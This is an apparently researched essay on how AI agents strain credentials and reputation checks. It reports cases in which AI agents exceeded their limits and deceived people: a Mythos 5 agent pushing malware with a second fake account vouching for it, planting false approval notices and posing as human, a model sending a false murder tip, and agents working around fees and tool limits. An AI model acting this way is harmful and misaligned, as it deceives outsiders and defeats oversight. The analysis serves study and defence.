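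Reviewing code properly can take longer than writing it, so maintainers also consider who sent it. They are more receptive to an account that is several years old and has had many changes accepted than to a new one, and GitHub puts a "Contributor" label beside comments from people whose code the project has already merged. Comments from other users also help, especially if someone reports that they tried the change and it worked. History and endorsements therefore serve as credentials, although nobody has checked who is behind the accounts.

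A contributor whose last 50 fixes worked can probably write another that works, but that history is much weaker evidence about what the contributor wants. An endorsement from the author's second account adds no evidence under Goldman's test.

### XZ Utils

The best-known abuse of this system took more than two years. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system, and in 2021 Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. That autumn, an account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In the spring of 2022, two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the spring of 2023, Tan was publishing official releases.

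In February 2024 Tan published a release with a backdoor that could have let anyone holding a particular key run commands on affected computers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Tan and at least one other account then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

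Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Nobody has proved that the people behind Tan also ran the accounts that pressured Collin, though those accounts had almost no history and went quiet once Tan had a role.

Tan's patches, like the invented borrowers' on-time repayments, were real but revealed little about Tan's intentions. Collin's acceptance then served as a credential with the Linux distributors, who took releases from XZ's official maintainers. Freund's check didn't depend on anyone's reputation because he was measuring how long logins took.

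### What the institute tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what attackers could do with new AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cyber range, a simulated network with a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

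On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122. In ten of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs for Mythos 5, one of its own models, and the other figures in the table follow from AISI's totals.

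| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The zeros for the five other models are also weaker evidence than they look, because each model had only about nine runs on average. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would show no misbehavior in nine runs about 39% of the time.

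### One author, two accounts

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to *UK Cyber Test*, which Gooding wrote for the security company Socket to summarize AISI's technical report. The agent searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with AISI. It wrongly concluded that if it could get malicious code into one developer's project, a computer inside the test would download it.

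Reuters (2026) later identified the project as myNetwork, a network scanning program, and reconstructed the argument from archived messages and emails. The agent submitted an update containing malware from an account called miraholt31. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied as miraholt31 that the update was harmless. Then the agent used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree that the update was clean and press the maintainer to accept it.

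Extracts from the technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), leave little doubt that the model meant the second account to look independent of the first. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it planning a comment that would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". This is circular corroboration in its simplest form, since the same model wrote for both accounts.

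Two accounts had now called the code safe, and one had called it malware. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him evaluate it before concluding that he had been right. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the update "for security reasons".

Demir didn't have much of a credential himself. More than 20 internships had turned him down, and he was on GitHub to build up a portfolio, because some in the industry take a programmer's activity there as a sign of productivity. A maintainer who went by reputation might have had little reason to prefer him to Lena Brandt. But his claim was about the code, and anyone with the skill could test it. (The test carried some risk. Gooding reports that it briefly let the agent run commands inside Demir's isolated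 environment, though the agent didn't get out of it or obtain any passwords.)

It isn't clear whether the maintainer would have caught the malware without the warning. AISI credits both the maintainer and the member of the public, and admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The XZ campaign was built on two years of useful work, which neither account in the fake endorsement had done. But the endorsement took the agent only hours, and it made the one person who had spotted the malware doubt himself.

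The agent also tried emailing both maintainers as invented people. Willison's extracts include a message it left for the next AI agent to read, in which it posed as an automated bot and falsely announced that the pull request had been approved and was only waiting for someone to merge it. A person might have looked for the approval, but a coding agent that took such notices at face value would have been relying on the word of the pull request's own author.

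### Accounts that later agents inherited

AISI ran the agents separately, but some of them found material that others had left on the public internet. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. Gooding describes an agent that had published a working credential for its GitHub account, and agents in other runs took over the account. They left messages for one another on a shared project page.

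An account's history is evidence about its current user only if the user hasn't changed, and a login doesn't show whether they have. People can already lend, sell or steal accounts, but here the agents passed them on without any person arranging it.

This matters because a single run may last only a day or two, too short for a fraud like XZ, which took Jia Tan more than two years. But if each run can pick up the account where an earlier one left it, the account can build up a two-year history even if no run lasts a week. The good patches in that history might come from agents doing honest work, and a later dishonest agent could still exploit them.

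Nothing like that happened in July. All the activity took place between the 25th and the 28th, so the accounts had almost no history to pass on. GitHub suspended the account that agents had shared, and Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

Inherited accounts also make it harder to work out afterwards who did what. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, says companies that use agents should check whether each machine identity belongs to one system, one owner and one period of authorisation, and whether their records show when another agent reuses it. Outside maintainers can't see those records, so the advice helps investigators more than it helps the next maintainer deciding whether to merge code.

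### How much the test itself explains

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution, partly because of its own mistakes. The worst was a faulty prompt. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that agents on the harder range got instructions written for the easier one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, Gooding adds, the prompt prohibited the intended way into the network. The agents therefore had reason to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents did the same with the correct instructions.

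AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). It says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. It had no monitoring that could block actions in real time, and it concedes that it didn't revisit the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Other caveats limit what anyone can conclude about agents elsewhere:

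- AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.
- The public can't get these models in the configurations that AISI tested, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.
- No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off part of AISI's systems in which it ran. The internet connection was there on purpose.
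- The investigation found no real-world harm. Some actions did have limited effects, such as code from one run that executed inside at least 53 of GitHub's own isolated containers.
- AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that the people were part of the exercise. The evidence was mixed.

The last point was especially hard to settle in August because AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which it warned might be less faithful than the full text.

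Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had an open connection and no cyber filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the pattern "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Both readings fit AISI's view that the agent was trying to finish its task. An agent built to be good at breaking into networks will presumably think of social engineering, which is a normal part of doing so.

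AISI was more struck that the agent had deceived a real person at length without anyone prompting it to. Whether the deception was prompted is the important question for people who train models, but it makes less difference to a maintainer. A criminal could have got the same comments onto the page by asking for them, if he had a model this capable without working filters.

### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

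AISI studied this question in the autumn, with access to the full reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Long-running agents periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was an uninvolved human and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

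With about four facts added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued with the task instead, it kept attacking in all 25 trials, even with all 16 facts added. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. In 90% of its answers, it took a project file containing instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI character, but many human programmers have such a file because they use Claude. In some answers, it argued that the maintainer must belong to the exercise because a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in doubt. Every bad argument the researchers identified favoured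 carrying on, and they conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning".

The agent's original summary had also described real people as "personas". Each time it resumed work, it would have read its own guess as established fact, the error Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering. This can't have been the main cause, though, because the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in every experiment and the attacks continued.

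Järviniemi and colleagues rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. They also lack details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so their explanation that training may have favoured convenient conclusions is a hypothesis. Even so, the experiments make it hard to explain the incident as an innocent misunderstanding, because a model that merely lacked the facts should have stopped when it got them.

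The same team ran a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training explains the improvement. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and AISI isn't confident that they would behave as well without that suspicion.

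### Anthropic's response and the outside review

Anthropic did not dispute the main facts. Its October assessment called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). By then the company had published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers this incident and three others involving its models. In it, the company blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

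Anthropic now asks anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep them off the internet by default, confirm that each challenge has a solution, and watch the runs live. Prompts should also set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description may turn out to be false, and the model then has to infer what else in the prompt is false.

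AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model, so both had an interest in what their investigations found, but both published findings that embarrassed them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether earlier disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI were a stunt to show off powerful products. That suspicion is less plausible when a government institute admits that the agent in its own test targeted strangers.

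AISI planned from the start to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. AISI said in its follow-up report that it was sharing the transcripts with METR for this review, which METR does not appear to have published yet. Anthropic has a separate agreement that gives METR wide access to its transcripts and staff, but it covers the company's other incidents.

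### An agent account with a track record

A GitHub account called Kai Gritun built its reputation in public some months before the AISI test. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) reports that the account dates from 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests within two weeks. Maintainers merged several, some into major projects. The account then emailed maintainers seeking paid work and cited the merged code as proof of competence.

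TechNadu calls Kai Gritun an autonomous agent, but it is unclear how much a person directed it. Someone could have chosen the projects and written the emails, or done little more than start the program.

Merged code is fair evidence of competence whoever wrote it, because each maintainer could judge the change on its merits, but it is poor evidence of who is asking for the work. The 103 requests went to 95 different projects, so most maintainers would have dealt with the account only once. Each could see a long list of contributions elsewhere, but hardly anyone had worked with the account long enough to know how it behaved. Jia Tan, by contrast, had to get along with Collin for a year or more.

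Some maintainers have stopped caring whether a person or a program wrote a change. GitHub interviewed the people who run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and listed the attack on reputation among the security lessons they had learned. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wants to know whether a contributor has thought about the feature. Another maintainer, Josh Lehman, said that maintainers on the project normally correct a submission themselves instead of sending it back. To do that they have to read the code, which is the check that caught miraholt31. But this adds work for every request, and an account like Kai Gritun's can send seven requests a day.

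## What AI agents can and cannot do at each kind of check

Maintainers who read the code can largely ignore who sent it. Most verifiers can't directly inspect what they care about, so they ask the applicant for something that is supposed to be hard to fake: a completed form, a document, a phone number or payment card, a live face, a person the law can hold responsible, or a long record. AI agents can supply some of these much more easily than others.

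AISI tested some of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), more than a year before its agent vouched for itself on GitHub. The benchmark was designed to assess whether an agent could copy itself onto new computers and keep running there. The agent would need money and rented machines, so the 86 tasks included getting past financial firms' "know your customer" (KYC) checks.

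The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks and to keep copies of themselves running for long.

The scoring was generous because a model got credit if at least one of ten attempts worked. An agent with a 7% chance on each independent attempt would score about 50%. That is a fair measure of a fraudster who can keep trying, but a bank that blocked applicants after two failures would let the same agent through only about 13% of the time.

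These scores are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put success on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Those tests cover many skills, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from passing identity checks more often. What agents have done on real websites is better evidence of what they can do in 2026.

| What the check demands | Agents alone | Agents and people together | Still unclear |
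|---|---|---|---|
| A completed form | Have opened accounts and sent a false tip to a police website | Run large numbers of accounts | How many false forms nobody notices |
| A plausible document | Struggled with KYC checks in 2025 | Have opened accounts with document images that AI probably made | Whether current agents can do it without a person |
| Control of a phone or payment card | Have got around a fee instead of paying it | People supply the phone, the card or the missing step | Whether an agent can get either without using somebody's name |
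| A live face | Little public evidence | Have fooled an employee on a video call | Whether agents can beat face checks in bulk |
| A legally answerable person | Cannot be one | A person can lend a name | What proposed laws in Delaware and Argentina would change |
| A long record | Have kept accounts going for days | People have built false records over years | Whether an agent can keep up a false identity for a year |

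### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told Philadelphia police that it might know something about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), its assignment was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for tips.

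Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the model's message, including the line "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. AISI made a similar mistake that month when it didn't tell its agents to leave outsiders alone.

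The form is open to anyone, so the model didn't have to pass an identity check. Police have good reason to keep it open, since a frightened witness may not want to prove who they are. The tip got into an official channel, but police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The Philadelphia police looked at the tip only because Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. The delay seems more worrying than the tip. The police had only a few lines of text that anyone could have written, but Anthropic had the records of its own test and still took more than two months to find the false tip and report it.

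The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its own tools. In another case, according to Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

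Anthropic found that these cases had minimal effects, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. That seems right for the harm done, but Anthropic's explanation applies to many ordinary checks. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A fee or a login page stops many people because they give up, but Claude sometimes looked for another way in, even though it wasn't trying to commit fraud.

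Anthropic responded by changing its training. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Neither step helps a website that receives forms from another developer's agent.

### Pictures of documents that don't exist

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents, which it advertised as AI-generated. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that its reporter had used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Federal prosecutors in New York later charged the Ukrainian man who ran the site. In 2026 he pleaded guilty to a scheme that had sold more than 10,000 images, including pictures of American passports, driving licences and Social Security cards.

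The software only produced a realistic picture with whatever name and photograph the customer wanted. The operator ran the shop and took the money, and the customers chose the false details, opened the accounts and decided what to do with them.

OnlyFake's customers, too, got only a picture of a licence or passport. No motor vehicle department had a record of the licence, and the passport had no chip. The fraud therefore worked only on verifiers that accepted a photograph of a document and didn't check it with the supposed issuer. GAO's investigator had exploited the same weakness in 2008, but he needed some skill and had to make each card himself, while OnlyFake's customers needed only a few dollars.

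In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, alerted banks that criminals had opened accounts with identity documents that the banks suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to receive money from other frauds. A bank looking at a forged licence usually can't tell which tool made it, but it doesn't need to, because a query to the issuer would catch the forgery either way.

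### Phones, cards and faces

Phones and cards can normally be traced to a person or a company with a contract, so an agent that wants one has to use its owner's, steal one, or get somebody to help. The best-known early example of such help comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the websites for the model, so it wasn't acting alone, but the test showed that an agent can sometimes get past a check meant to admit only humans by paying someone to complete it.

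A CAPTCHA or a text message therefore shows that a human or a phone was available at one moment. Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a specialist in information security law, makes a similar point in *ИИ-агенты могут регистрировать аккаунты на людей без их согласия* ("AI agents can register accounts in people's names without their consent"), from Агентство «Москва». He cites an October 2026 study by the security company Check Point describing people using AI automation to manage accounts in bulk, partly for financial fraud.

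Rashitkhanov argues that proving a living person is in front of the camera is a different task from filling in a form and uploading a photograph. He knows of too little public data to conclude that anyone is beating Russian face checks in bulk without human help. This lack of data is only weak evidence that the checks are working, because it concerns only Russian services and banks have little reason to publish their failures.

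Calls between colleagues are easier to fake because nobody on them is running a formal check. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email that seemed suspicious, then joined a video call on which the other participants were AI-made imitations of colleagues, including the chief financial officer. The call convinced the employee, who transferred about $25 million. This was circular corroboration, because the same fraudsters were behind both the email and the call. People planned the fraud, chose the victim and moved the money, and they used AI to create the faces and voices.

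Agentство «Москва» also reports on an American woman who discovered that somebody had opened an account in her name at a payment service. A fraudster used the account to cheat a buyer on Facebook out of $1,000. The service passed her details to the police, who arrested her, and she faces up to six years in prison. Nothing in the report suggests that an AI agent opened the account. But the police seem to have taken the service's record as evidence of who was using the account, when it may have shown only whose details somebody had typed in.

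### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea earns money by getting its citizens remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The American government has prosecuted several people who helped. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced one of them, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to prosecutors, her scheme used 68 stolen American identities to get work at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company.

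Chapman provided an American address. Employers sent laptops to her home, where she kept them running so that the workers seemed to be in the United States, and wages passed through her accounts. The scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before any chatbot could have done much of the work, so people could do this without AI.

Impostors have since used AI for part of this deception. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to spot security threats, hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. The photograph on his application was a stock picture altered with AI. Staff interviewed him by video four times and confirmed that he matched the photograph, but he had supplied it himself, as GAO's investigator had. The background check came back clean because the name belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 found out only when the laptop it had sent him started loading malware.

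Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes workers who relied on its Claude models far more heavily. They used Claude to invent careers, pass coding tests and then do the job itself. Some apparently could neither write code nor hold a professional conversation in English without it. Previously, the report argues, the number of workers was limited by how many people the regime could train. (Anthropic sees only how people use its own models, so it can't say how common this is.)

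AI supplied the skill, the English and the altered photograph. People supplied a stolen identity that would pass a background check, someone to appear at the interview, an address and somewhere to send the wages. AI weakened the coding test most. The test used to be a decent independent check of an applicant's ability, whatever his CV claimed, but it may now measure Claude's ability instead. That might not matter to an employer who mainly wants working code, but it should matter to one who is about to give the new engineer access to its systems.

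### Can an agent own or run a company?

At present an agent can't be the legally answerable person behind a company, because the law doesn't treat AI systems as persons. It can't own shares or make a contract on its own behalf, and whoever uses it remains responsible. In 2022 a customer relied on wrong advice about fares from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a credential shows the other party who an agent is and what it can access, but the extent of the agent's authority, and who bears the loss from an unauthorised act, remain matters for contract.

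It is less clear whether an agent can run a company. It can write the emails, keep the books and order supplies while the registered director, a person, does very little. Whether it can have formal control depends on the type of company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes in a footnote that Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (human beings). Limited liability companies (LLCs) have more freedom to decide who manages them. *Human Indignity* (2018) discusses an older argument by the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki that somebody could use existing law to put an LLC under the control of software.

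Proposals before two legislatures would make this simpler. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that a draft Delaware bill to let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders.

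But even the most autonomous version of the Argentine company would need people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, explains that a human representative would have to act for it wherever the law requires a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That would give an early creditor somebody to sue, but it may do less for a customer who deals with the company three years later.

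*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest case against such companies. Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. Their argument, as Markovic summarises it, starts from the fact that nobody in an M-corp can go to prison. The worst it faces is a fine or dissolution, so it can break the law whenever the expected profit is larger than the expected fine. Human managers also weigh profit against fines, but they have to consider the chance of a prison sentence too.

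Copying makes this worse. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows companies governed partly by software, and trading in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group floods the courts with challenges, moves the assets to sister companies and forms new ones. Several American states have banned AI personhood, but those bans wouldn't help much, because each M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software.

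People already do much of this. Michail Roerich's network had at least 60 companies, and Tax Policy Associates reports no prosecution over it, so prison may deter human fraudsters less than the argument assumes. Software would still greatly reduce the work of running a thousand companies rather than 60. But at the 2026 British fee of £100 each, registering a thousand would cost £100,000, and each would need a director who had proved his or her identity.

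Arbel and colleagues want the law to create something that sounds similar, an "algorithmic corporation" owned by identifiable humans but run by AIs. They argue that courts need a way to connect each AI's action to some human, and a way to punish an AI that acts without any human's knowledge. An AI has no body to lock up, and it can copy itself or vanish. But any AI pursuing a goal needs money and computing power. If a company holds the money and computing power, a fine that takes them away should deter whichever AIs control the company. Each official act would need the company's digital certificate, so a court could tell what the company had done.

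The two papers agree that every company should have an identifiable human behind it. Hoel and Aguirre want that person to have real control, while Arbel and colleagues would let AIs manage the company but would hold its owner liable for harm he or she could reasonably have prevented.

Against fraud, at least, the second plan works only on companies with something to lose. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which opposes legal personhood for AI, objects that making a machine pay damages is an empty formality if the machine owns nothing, and that people could "hide behind synthetic fronts". A company set up to get one false credential accepted will own as little as possible. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes such a company, which a parent creates to do something illegal and which then ceases to exist. Arbel and colleagues may well be right about a large AI-run business that has spent years accumulating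 assets, but Tom Barker would not set up a company like that.

Others think the dispute exaggerates how new the problem is. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that Argentina's plan could leave people ruled by non-human corporations. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, because they pursue profit whatever it does to people. That is fair about oil companies, but a harbour manager can at least take an oil company's directors to court. American judges don't seem eager to give company-style personhood to new kinds of entity. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of court decisions that found little support for it among them.

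Whichever side wins, an agent that needs an answerable person can already use one. Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. British front directors do the same job. A California law in force since January 2026 helps a little. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but the victim still has to find that person.

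In the United States this has become harder to do from official records. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) reports that an August 2026 rule permanently exempts companies formed in the country from telling the Treasury who owns them. Banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, but since February they have had to do so only when a customer opens its first account, unless something calls the earlier information into question or their own risk procedures require another check. This saves honest firms a lot of paperwork, but it also means that every later account relies on the first check.

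### Cheaper frauds, or different ones?

The documented cases mostly support the view that AI makes old frauds cheaper. Forged licences, false workers and invented companies all predate AI agents. The other view is that agents change which frauds are worth committing, because they can keep trying indefinitely and make a thousand attempts at once.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because a large enough fall in cost changes which frauds are profitable. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a fraud works on 2% of attempts, so a fraudster needs an average of 50 attempts for each success. Each attempt costs $60 of a person's time or $2 of an agent's. In the last column, the verifier demands something an agent can't supply, so the fraudster has to pay a person $50 per attempt to provide it.

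| Invented figures | By hand | Agent alone | Agent plus paid human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $60 | $2 | $52 |
| Cost of one success | $3,000 | $100 | $2,600 |
| Profit if a success brings in $20,000 | $17,000 | $19,900 | $17,400 |
| Profit if a success brings in $500 | –$2,500 | $400 | –$2,100 |

The large fraud was already worth doing by hand, and the agent raises its profit by about 17%. The New Jersey ring's invented borrowers, at roughly $30,000 each, and the jobs that Chapman's scheme obtained belong in the large-fraud row. The small fraud is new because nobody would have attempted it by hand, so the verifier may never have needed a defence against it.

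Adding one small step that needs a person is enough to reverse that. Under these assumptions, a check can be useful without catching more fraudsters, as long as every attempt requires something that software can't make easier or less expensive, such as a trip to a post office or a helper with a real passport. Honest applicants normally have to do this only once, while the fraudster has to do it 50 times.

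Verifiers can also learn from failed attempts. Unlike a person, who may change tactics after 50 refusals, 50 copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistakes, so a verifier that compares the applications might block them all with one rule. If that cut the success rate from 2% to 0.2%, each success would cost the agent's owner $1,000, and the $500 fraud would no longer be profitable. This works only for a verifier that sees many of the attempts, and most of the maintainers who heard from Kai Gritun saw just one of its pull requests.

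Failed attempts also take up reviewers' time. If each takes six minutes to reject, the 50 attempts behind one success take five hours to review and cost the fraudster $100. A police force can ignore one invented murder tip, but if it received a thousand a week, it would have to filter tips much more strictly and would probably lose some true ones.

Persistence could matter most for long records. Maintaining an invented person's record for a year might take somebody 12 hours, or $360 at $30 an hour. An agent might do it for $12, and could maintain thousands of these records at once. If one identity in ten eventually succeeds, each success costs $3,600 by hand and $120 with agents. These figures are also invented, and they depend on an agent keeping the person's details consistent for a year. The worst run in AISI's July test lasted 34.5 hours. Checking an account's age would still protect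 the verifier a little, because running more agents in parallel doesn't make a new account age faster.

Most of this depends on the $50 for human help, which could rise or fall. Agents may learn to pass face checks, which would bring the cost of that step close to zero. They may also get better at finding and managing people to do it for them. But human helpers risk prison, and Chapman's sentence of eight and a half years should make the next helper charge more.

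## Badges and registries for AI agents, and agents that do the checking

Businesses have trouble with honest agents too. If an agent orders $5,000 of paint, the shop needs to know who will pay and whether that person agreed to the purchase. Customers have doubts of their own. Digital Transactions' *Proof and Enigma Take on Agentic Trust with a Certificate Program* (2026) cites a June survey in which only 19% of adults trusted agents to follow guidance when making everyday purchases. Several groups now offer or propose credentials for agents, which may answer any of four questions:

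1. Which software is this, down to the model and version?
2. Who operates it?
3. What may it do, and on whose authority?
4. Has it behaved well so far?

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity cover which model is running, which the operator knows; what the agent may spend, which the customer decides; and how it has behaved, which past clients know. A good record becomes less useful if the operator switches to a different model. A developer raised this problem in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposal for registering agents, because an agent's entry doesn't have to identify its model.

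### What the schemes rest on

ERC-8004 and ERC-8126 are proposals for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record that no single company controls). AGTP-TRUST is part of a proposed network protocol for agents, and AgentRisk is a scoring service with a badge. The vLEI is a digitally signed version of the legal entity identifier.

| Scheme | Status | What the applicant first has to show | What it mainly addresses |
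|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Still a draft in April 2026, but in use since January | Very little, beyond paying a transaction fee | How the agent has behaved, through ratings |
| ERC-8126 | Final text by June 2026 | An ERC-8004 entry with a file describing the agent | Whether its website, code and wallet look safe |
| AGTP-TRUST | One author's draft, due to expire on 30 December 2026 | For the top tier, control of a web domain or an entry in a public log, plus a signed software package | Who operates it |
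| AgentRisk badge | Launched in May 2026 | Control of a code repository or profile page | How it has behaved |
| vLEI | In use since about 2022 | An LEI, and identity checks on the company's representatives | Who operates it, and who may act for the company |

"Final" means that the authors have settled the text of ERC-8126. It doesn't mean that anyone has shown the scores to be accurate.

### One agent, from registration to risk score

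*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries, one each for agents' identities, ratings, and independent checks of their work. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) added a way to turn technical checks on a registered agent into a risk score from 0 (best) to 100. Suppose Tom Barker, who still employs no surveyors, sets up an agent to sell his ship surveys.

1. Barker registers the agent and gets a number. Anyone can do this.
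2. He writes a file with the agent's name, description, picture, web address and wallet (the account that receives its payments). The description mentions an experienced team of surveyors.
3. A verification company looks up the file and checks what it lists. The picture shows no sign of tampering and scores 10. The website is reachable and secure, which scores 5. The wallet has a transaction history and isn't on a list of known threats, so it scores 15. Two further checks cover blockchain code, which Barker doesn't have.
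4. The company averages the scores. The result is 10, which falls in the "Low Risk" tier.
5. A harbour manager's purchasing agent finds Barker's agent and sees a risk score of 10.

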